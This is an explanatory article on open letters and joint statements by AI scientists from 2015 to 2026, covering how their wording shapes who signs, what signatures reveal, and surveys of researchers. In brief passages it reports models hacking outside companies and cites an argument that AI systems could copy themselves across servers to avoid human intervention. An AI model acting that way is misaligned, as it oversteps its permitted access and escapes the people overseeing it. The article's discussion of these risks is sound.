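# Collective public statements by senior AI scientists and their influence inside AI companies

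## Collective statements by AI scientists since 2015

A collective statement is a short public text that many people endorse by name, such as an open letter, a petition or a one-sentence declaration. Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of them about the dangers of their own field. In the first, in January 2015, they called for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the United States government to help develop ways to control how fast the technology advances.

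The signatories of these statements usually include some senior AI scientists, meaning widely recognised researchers at universities or at the head of a company's research, as well as people from other fields. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Later names include the chief executive of OpenAI, a US congressman, a former prime minister of Nepal and the musician Grimes. They all endorsed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

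### Surveys, joint papers and company positions

Signatures are a poor measure of what a profession thinks, because they don't show how many people saw the text and didn't sign. A thousand names could come from 1,200 readers or from 50,000. A survey puts the same questions to a chosen group and counts the people who disagree. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in this way. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paraphrased the result in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that the median respondent saw roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Scher's institute is a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) with present methods, but the median includes the answers of optimists. Survey respondents are normally anonymous,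 however, so a signed statement is more useful to readers who want to know what a particular scientist, such as Hinton, thinks.

A joint paper is a position paper with many authors or named endorsers, who argue their case at length and make recommendations. For example, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release from before an international AI summit, argues that AI systems could gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy themselves across server networks to avoid human intervention. It warns that this could end in a large-scale loss of life if unchecked. A reader can attack any step of such an argument, and its authors have to agree on every step, which is a much heavier commitment than agreeing on a single sentence.

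A company can also act on its own position, whereas people who sign a collective statement have no power over a training schedule unless they also run the company. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models before release, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, from around the start of December 2026, reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

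Companies and other organisations also sign joint letters, which are easy to confuse with statements by scientists. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison counted 235 companies behind a July 2026 letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download. A month later, more than 100 technology and financial firms called for urgent work on cyber defence (*OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. These statements show what institutions are willing to support, but almost nothing about what any particular scientist believes. The distinction is less clear when a chief executive signs as an individual. Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July 2026 and also signed the employees'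 letter published the next day.

### What a statement can do

The simplest effect of a collective statement is to inform. A minister who had assumed that only outsiders worry about AI can learn otherwise from the list of professors who signed. This would work just as well if every reader saw the list in private.

Unlike private reading, publication creates common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Suppose a manager tells ten people, one at a time, that Friday's meeting is off. Some may still go to the room in case a colleague hasn't heard and is waiting there. If the manager instead tells all ten together, each person sees the others hear the news, so they can all safely stay away.

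This matters for AI because many of the actions under discussion only make sense if others take them too. A researcher may be willing to object to a project if twenty colleagues will also object, and a firm may be willing to slow down if its rivals do. The Center for AI Safety said that one aim of its 2023 statement was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the worst risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

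A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. In a laboratory of 100 people, for example, 60 might think the work should go more slowly, while each of them guesses that only about ten colleagues agree. Nobody raises it, and the silence makes the guess look right. If 50 of them sign a public statement, everyone quickly learns that the guess was wrong. But if only eight sign, perhaps because the other 52 were waiting to see some names first, everyone will conclude that the guess was about right. A statement with few signatures can therefore leave the signatories' cause worse off than no statement.

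It is hard to establish whether AI researchers were ever in a state of pluralistic ignorance. The Center for AI Safety explained its 2023 statement partly by the difficulty people have in voicing concern about the most severe risks. That difficulty is equally consistent with pluralistic ignorance and with ordinary caution about one's employer or reputation, which people can feel even when they know what their colleagues think. Signatures show only the minimum number of people who hold the view. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a survey that asks researchers both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe.

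Finally, signatories can demand action from someone able to take it, but many statements have no such addressee. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction contains no specific measure. Two months earlier, by contrast, the signatories of another letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training of the most capable models for six months, and had specified which models the pause should cover.

### The main statements, 2015 to 2026

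The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, organised four of the six best-known statements up to the end of 2025. The next two came from company employees. Two more statements, about as prominent, have appeared since the beginning of October 2026. Academics published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) on 13 October. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacked the company's reputation for safety. *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz's news round-up of early December, covered a joint statement on cryptography by eight companies and an open letter from one former Anthropic employee, but neither is a collective statement by scientists.

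| Statement | Date | Organiser | Addressee | Request | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Mainly academics; also company researchers and public figures |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers and developers | Follow shared principles, such as no corner-cutting on safety | Academics and leaders of AI laboratories |
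| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI laboratories | Halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Academics and public figures; hardly any company leaders |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Academics, heads of the main AI companies, public figures |
| Right to Warn | June 2024 | Current and former OpenAI employees | AI companies | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
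| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Academics and public figures of left and right; no AI company leaders at launch |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | Private individuals | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse military demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | Employees of Google and OpenAI |
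| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Company employees | US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of AI companies, including chief scientists |
| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* | October 2026 | Academic scientists | AI developers and testers; governments | Isolate AI models capable of hacking; set up an international body; report containment failures | About 400 scientists, mostly academics |
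| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | November 2026 | Disputed | The public | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe company | Academics from many fields, founders, campaigners |

For the first eight years, the typical signatory was an academic, and the typical statement addressed either the profession or no specific audience. Company leaders signed some statements but not others. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that heads of laboratories agreed to the Asilomar principles in 2017, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a sceptic about extinction risk from AI. Leaders of all the major AI companies signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, though almost none had signed the pause letter. They were absent again from the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which drew more than 1,000 experts and public figures, according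 to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. SpaceDaily lists the businessman Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, alongside Hinton and Bengio.

Employees of AI companies began issuing collective statements in June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, called for protection for staff who speak about risks. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to hold to the limits that Anthropic had set on military use of its models. Some signed anonymously after the organisers had verified their employer or identity. In July, a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI drew 1,134 signatures on its first day (Alina Maria Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and Willison put the count at 1,324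 by 2 August. The signatories worked at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI is developed, including the option to slow it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

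### Scientists outside and inside the companies

Professors who sign collective statements don't depend on AI products for their salaries, which makes their warnings easier to believe, and universities rarely punish anyone for signing. But professors usually know about unreleased systems only secondhand, and they can't resign in protest from a company like OpenAI. Company researchers see those systems firsthand. They may also own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements, so their silence is hard to interpret, while a warning from them goes against their financial interest.

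Scientists who work at AI companies also have leverage over their employers that professors lack. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He is advocating more pressure on AI companies and gives no figures for how many people leave or turn down jobs for such reasons, but the mechanism is plausible because these firms compete for a small pool of researchers.

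Many signatories have both university and company affiliations. The 2023 list gives Samuel Bowman's affiliation as New York University and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan's as Princeton and Google DeepMind. Others move between employers, such as Schulman, who signed in 2023 as a co-founder of OpenAI and in 2026 from Thinking Machines.

Between 2023 and July 2026, the main signatories of the best-known statements shifted from academics towards company staff, but academics continued to sign statements. Hinton and Bengio both signed statements from the Beijing and Venice meetings of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series that brings together senior scientists from China and the West. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 scientists asked for an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum safety measures, including model registration. Two years later, 42 Fellows and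 Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent its president *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).

The October 2026 letter is the clearest counter-example. Its signatories came from 34 countries, according to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), and most work at universities or public research institutes. The letter followed a series of accidents. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged that their models had hacked outside companies. Many signatories specialise in computer security, which is directly relevant to the letter's request to disconnect such models from the internet by default. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures.

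The November statement is harder to classify. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* credits the Center for AI Safety with publishing it, whereas the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the organisation as having joined a coalition in signing it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories by 18 November. Some are AI scientists, among them the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but the list also includes a Nobel laureate in economics, another in physics and a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. It was signed both by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building AI faster.

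## How the wording decides who will sign

Soares and Verdon disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, yet both could sign a statement about one company's reputation for safety. People can sign the same statement for different reasons if it omits what they disagree about. Much of a drafter's job is therefore deciding what to omit, and four choices matter most.

The drafter of a statement can describe a danger or also demand action on it. Suppose ten researchers all fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. Four of them want the state to license AI companies, three want a pause in training, and three want more safety research. All ten can sign a statement that only describes the danger, but only three can sign one that also calls for a pause.

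Timing also affects who will sign. A statement can call for action now, or it can ask governments and companies to prepare in case they have to act later. People who think the danger is real but don't think the evidence yet justifies stopping anything can still sign a request to prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* needed to agree only on the need to prepare.

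Drafters must also decide whether to name extinction. The word makes the signatories' fear clear, but it puts off researchers who find the idea far-fetched or who care more about present harms such as biased software. In Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, called it historically the most controversial of the risks. Writing only of "serious risks" avoids the dispute, but then a reader can't tell whether the signatories fear human extinction or something as minor as spam. The July 2026 letter described the danger only in general terms, and Krueger told Fortune he guessed that many people's motive was just "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes.

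Finally, a drafter can write one sentence or a full argument. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that in a longer text "people might object to small details". If a letter makes ten claims, and 95% of researchers accept each one independently of the others, only about 60% accept all ten (0.95 to the tenth power). In practice, researchers who accept one claim are more likely to accept the others, so the loss is usually smaller, but each added claim can only shrink the group that agrees with everything.

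| Statement | Risk or action | Timing | Danger named | Heads of frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Action | Immediately, for six months | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | Hardly any signed |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Risk | None | Extinction | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Action | Immediately, but against systems nobody had yet built | None in the main text; extinction comes last in a list in the preamble | None signed at launch |
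| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Action | Preparation | Left general | Amodei signed |

Company leaders signed statements that required nothing of them or called for a government to prepare, and mostly did not sign those that called for a stop. This suggests that wording affects who signs, but the four texts differ in several ways, and the industry changed a great deal over the three years. The fairest comparison is between the two texts from spring 2023, which came out about two months apart and involved many of the same people.

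### The Statement on AI Risk

The main claim of the May 2023 statement is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The drafters named a risk without making a demand, set no date, chose the most controversial danger and kept the statement as short as possible.

Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his career, researchers had treated extinction risk as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hendrycks's organisation published the statement, and Hendrycks gave most of the public explanations for its form. It's unclear which of them first proposed keeping it to a single sentence.

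Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about how things might go wrong and what to do. He told Roose, for *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because this would dilute the message. They put some of what they left out in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The preamble mentions a broad range of urgent risks from AI, so researchers worried about present harms could find them there even though the statement left them out.

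The organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed, according to Roose. By late May the wording was fixed and other organisations were recruiting signatories. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that Tegmark sent the finished sentence to people in his institute's network under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The statement appeared on 30 May, two months after the pause letter, but it's unclear when Krueger began work on it and therefore how long the drafting took.

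Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause letter's call, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from all three among the signatories, along with others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Senior researchers signed too. The Center's list includes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, two other OpenAI co-founders, the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, and more than twenty people at Google DeepMind. Meta's leaders did not sign, but a research scientist and a marketing-science director at the company did.

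Meyer concluded that the change came about because company leaders liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 22-word sentence is hardly more nuanced, but it does not call for a pause.

I think this is partly right about the text, but it doesn't fit everything Altman was doing at the time.

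In the week before the statement appeared, he and two colleagues had publicly proposed an international safety organisation modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. He had also backed government licences for makers of large models. He was willing to name remedies, at least ones that also bound his rivals. Because the statement named no remedy, both he and people who wanted a pause could sign it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

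In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is a demand for action, but it applies to a kind of system that nobody had built.

The statement's preamble lists several dangers, beginning with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with possible extinction, while the main text mentions none. That order helps to explain the range of signatories, because someone who fears for jobs, civil liberties or human dignity can sign without taking a view on extinction. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories including a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs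 of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and more than 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both this statement and the one from 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign again, and none of the prominent signatories named in Hardin's announcement currently works at a frontier AI company. The wording is an obvious reason, since a prohibition would stop work that several of these companies openly pursue. But their leaders may also have become less willing to sign anything about extinction. Mowshowitz suggested asking the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the 22-word sentence they signed then. If Altman refused,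 the new wording could not be the reason.

How the institute drafted its statement is harder to trace than how the 2023 statement was written. Supporters circulated the text privately for some time before the launch, and one of them believed that the organisers had secured several major signatories before approaching anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the drafters had added the two conditions as a compromise to win over people who would reject an outright ban.

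The conditions had the opposite effect on at least one reader. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, said he would have kept quiet if the text had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because he could have taken that as a moral declaration. The words about safety made it look like a policy, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, Ball's reaction shows that adding a qualification can lose support as well as gain it, because it gives critics a procedure to examine.

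Ball also argued that a prohibition would work only if a global body enforced it, that such a body would hold dangerous power, and that people were signing up to this without noticing. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they share an aim before they work out a plan. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which campaigners made without defining "child" or "labour". The comparison is a good defence of vague demands in general, but it doesn't address Ball's worry about enforcement. A country can ban child labour on its own, whereas a superintelligence built anywhere might endanger everyone.

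Even the statement's supporters interpret it differently. In Hardin's announcement, Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. The preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the announcement's definition requires only "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but was poor at planning might meet only the announcement's definition. This difference hardly matters in a general declaration, but a regulator would have to choose between the two definitions.

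### Writing first or asking first

An organiser can write a statement and then look for people to sign it, or can first ask the people whose names matter most what they would sign. In 2025 a small group of campaigners took the first approach. They wrote a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence and circulated it privately among people who had done technical research on AI safety. Some declined to sign even though they agreed that a ban would be good. The campaigners defended their method, which started an argument about how to draft such statements.

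The campaigners wanted policymakers and the public to learn that many experts favoured a ban, and such readers give up on text full of qualifications and jargon. But nearly all researchers have a favourite wording. If an organiser invites fifty of them to improve a sentence, each will want to add a particular concern or remove an ambiguous word, and the changes that please one person will put off another. The campaigners thought it better to offer one simple sentence that is roughly right. Anyone who signs can publish a fuller view elsewhere.

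Late changes also create work for the organiser and can lose signatures. Suppose forty people have signed and the forty-first asks for a different verb. The organiser has to write to all forty again, and if five don't reply because they are travelling or have lost interest, the statement loses five signatures and gains one.

A critic replied that the refusals probably came from drafting the statement before consulting the signatories. Campaigners judge a sentence by its effect on the public, but researchers tend to ask whether it is exactly what they believe, which the critic thought was a good habit. The critic therefore thought the organiser should ask the most wanted signatories, before drafting anything, what the statement would need to contain or avoid for them to sign. The organiser would then write a draft based on their answers, which would already have some support, and revise it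 until nobody in that group had a serious objection. Another participant compared this to how scientific societies write position statements.

Asking researchers about the wording first would have exposed at least one avoidable problem. Some told the campaigners that they couldn't support a permanent ban. The text didn't call the ban permanent, but it didn't say how it might end either. The campaigners might then have chosen a phrase such as "a ban or a pause", which would have let people sign whether they wanted to stop for good or only for a time.

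The drawback of asking first is that the people asked get a veto. If company leaders are among them, they can remove any request that would constrain their companies, and later signatories are offered only the remaining text. There is no evidence that this happened in 2023, and it is unclear whether Hinton or the other early readers changed the wording.

The two procedures are also easy to combine, with a few people negotiating the text and everyone else then accepting or declining it as written. The 2023 statement seems to have worked roughly like this, since a small group saw it early and Tegmark's contacts received a finished sentence. The critic recalled that the organisers had spent quite a while revising it, but the critic was an outsider. Nobody has compared the two procedures by, for example, approaching similar researchers in both ways and counting who signs.

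### What a broader text gives up

In 2023, the much milder Statement on AI Risk gained the signatures of the heads of AI companies and their senior staff, but more strongly worded texts drew more signatures overall. More than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter when it became news, against about 350 for the Statement, and the call to prohibit superintelligence drew tens of thousands. These totals partly reflect how widely each organiser opened the list.

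Which text is easier to sign depends on the person. For Altman, it was the 2023 sentence, because it contained no demand. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data. Brownell reports that he declined Tegmark's invitation to sign the 2023 sentence, which contained the word "extinction", because he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science.

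Broad wording can make a statement's meaning unclear. A policymaker told one of the 2025 campaigners that the Statement on AI Risk didn't make clear that experts wanted countries to cooperate against anyone building a dangerous superintelligence. The campaigner agreed that it was ambiguous, and said a reader could take it as a request for more research money, or as scientists explaining why they do their jobs. The complaint is fair, because a safety researcher who wants a larger grant, a chief executive who wants a licensing system and an activist who wants to shut the company down can all agree that extinction risk should be a priority.

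Two years after the sentence was released, the same campaigner nevertheless found it more useful than any other in conversations about extinction risk, because it showed sceptical listeners in a few seconds that leading scientists and company heads took the danger seriously. This is one advocate's experience, but it fits the organisers' aim. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center for AI Safety hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. One reader commented there that it was "nuts" for something so obvious to have been outside that range. Even a bland sentence can be informative if people were previously afraid to say it. An early sign of a change in tone came at the White House, where, according to *AI #14*, nobody laughed this time when the question of extinction came up.

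Vague wording is also harder to discredit later. The call to treat extinction as a priority set no deadline, so nobody can say that one has passed. The pause letter tied its request to GPT-4 and a period of six months, and companies soon built much more capable models. Mowshowitz was glad at first that the letter existed but later decided it was a mistake, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause in 2023.

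A long report can persuade in ways that a one-sentence statement can't. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) argues that brief statements are easier to dismiss than reports such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress that includes data and appendices and that US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read. But such a report mainly shows what its few authors think, so an organiser who also wants to show broad agreement still needs a short statement.

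Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments to the 2023 sentence. In January 2026 he argued for stronger wording in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, whose title changes "global" to "overriding". It's hard to imagine the heads of three AI companies signing that version, since a company that made reducing extinction risk its overriding priority could hardly keep racing its rivals to release the next model.

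## Why scientists sign, and what a signature shows

Ramón Brena, who signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and personal data, was fairly typical of its early supporters. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. Almost none had much hope of the six-month halt in training that the letter demanded, and some disagreed with most of the text. They signed because they wanted AI developers, regulators or the public to take notice. A list of signatures therefore may not show that the signers agree with most of what a letter says.

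### Interviews with early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT, expecting that messages from an MIT address would get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 of them from people they spoke to personally. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

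The two students also made questionnaires for people who had no time to talk. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 their agreement with statements, for example that a moratorium was necessary, that one would happen, and that the letter reflected their own thoughts. The paper charts these ratings in an appendix. The main text draws on the conversations and written comments. It describes how common a view was with phrases such as "almost none" and "several", so it can't support precise percentages.

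Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute, and those who did may have had more to say about the letter, or more doubts about it, than the rest. MIT is over-represented by design. Every interviewee read and approved the passages about them, which gave them a chance to soften anything embarrassing, though some of the remaining quotes are very blunt. The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when the letter had already made headlines and a pause looked unlikely. By then, someone who in March had hoped for a pause might have remembered hoping only for attention.

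Still, some of the signatories who answered disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that any signatory expected a six-month pause. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you sign if you agree with it on average. The students took this to be the consensus.

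Everyone the students heard from did agree that companies were developing AI too fast and with too little restraint. Their reasons included disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the power of a few large firms, and the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data. Only a few worried about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it, while Vardi preferred to deal with "the clear and present danger".

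The signatories also wanted to reach different audiences. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy for the letter to draw public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates signed partly because prominent people already had, which gave the letter a good chance of being noticed.

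Others were thinking of the companies. Several interviewees didn't regard AI developers as villains, and blamed competition for the pace. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to join in. Peter Reiner, a professor in the psychiatry department at the University of British Columbia, suggested that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". An executive who delays a product normally has to explain to investors why a rival released one first. After a letter like this one, the executive can defend the delay as responsible by pointing to the hundreds of experts who asked for it.

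Reiner believed that companies had slowed down, but admitted nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Perilli thought the idea naive, because people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI wouldn't let a group of researchers get in their way. Both men were judging the companies from outside. Cover helps only managers who already want to be careful, so each man could be right about different companies.

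### What a reader may infer from a signature

A signature is evidence of a belief only to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that half of worried scientists would sign a strongly worded text, and a tenth of unworried ones would. A signature then multiplies the odds that a scientist is worried by five. If 80% of worried scientists and 60% of unworried ones would sign a vaguer text, a signature on that one multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

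The difference is easier to see in a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, 200 of them worried, who all read both texts.

| Text (invented figures) | Worried scientists who sign | Unworried scientists who sign | Total signatures | Worried share of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 180 | 56% |
| Vague | 160 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 640 | 25% |

The vague text gets more than three times as many signatures, but a reader learns very little from each one. A signatory of the vague text has a 25% chance of being worried, compared with 20% for a scientist picked at random. An organiser with 640 signatures has therefore shown that the text is popular, but not that scientists are worried.

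Refusing to sign is also evidence of what a scientist thinks. In the same example, unworried scientists are 1.8 times as likely as worried ones to decline the strong text (90% against 50%), and twice as likely to decline the vague one (40% against 20%). So refusing the vague text is better evidence of someone's views than signing it. But a missing name is evidence of this kind only if the reader knows that the person saw the text and decided against it. LeCun's absence from the October 2026 letter is informative mainly because he has also given his own view of the incidents behind it, whereas most absent scientists have given no explanation.

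The ratio also depends on the belief in question. If the interviewees were typical, a signature on the pause letter was good evidence that the person thought AI development was moving too fast. It was much weaker evidence that they wanted a halt of exactly six months, and weaker still that they expected AI to cause human extinction. Newspapers that treated the signatories as people who feared the apocalypse misread the list. The interviews can't provide a ratio for any of these beliefs, because that would require knowing how many people with the opposite view also signed. The students also talked to one non-signatory, the retired Microsoft vice-president Yu-Ting Kuo, who shared many of the signatories' worries.

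People also see who else has signed. Suppose that a few famous names raise the share of worried scientists who sign the strong text from 50% to 60%, and the share of unworried ones from 10% to 30%, because the letter now looks respectable or influential. Worried scientists are then only twice as likely as unworried ones to sign, rather than five times. Baeza-Yates's explanation suggests that something like this happens, and Tegmark clearly counted on it when he put famous names in the subject line of his May 2023 invitation. The first few signatures may therefore be better evidence of the signers' opinions than the next few hundred.

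### Surveys as a check on the lists

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from the main AI conferences since 2016, and its surveys also count people who disagree. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, well before the accidents and public warnings of summer 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled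 three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Scher's paraphrase was therefore too narrow, because it mentioned only the killing of everyone. A respondent who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could also have answered 10%. Surveys have wording problems too, as the same edition's forecasts show. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2098.

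The AI Impacts survey result most useful for judging collective statements is about the pace of AI development. Asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If those shares hold across the whole sample, an organiser could list more than 500 published AI researchers who would like AI to slow down, or just as many who would like it to speed up, and either list would look impressive in a newspaper. Support for more safety research was much broader, at 72%, so a letter in favour of it would come closer to representing the field.

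Surveys are also subject to self-selection. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous edition, objected that only 15% of those invited had responded and that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey, but credited the organisers with trying to limit this bias. Grace, of AI Impacts, later defended the method in the organisation's *FAQ*, saying that people underrated it because of misunderstandings and perhaps because the 2022 edition was described too tersely.

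The objection is still serious. In the latest edition, roughly 760 people put the danger at 10% or more, which is about 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. It's very unlikely that everyone who didn't respond would put it lower, but the survey alone can't rule that out. Comparing response rates by country or seniority can't rule it out either, because worried people could be more likely to answer within every group.

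Other surveys suggest that researchers usually think first of dangers other than extinction. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London poll of 4,260 researchers, taken in summer 2024. According to Portfolio, only 3% mentioned existential risk when asked to name their main worry in their own words. This is consistent with the median of 10%, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still worry more from day to day about disinformation, which 83% of the AI Impacts respondents considered a cause for substantial or extreme concern.

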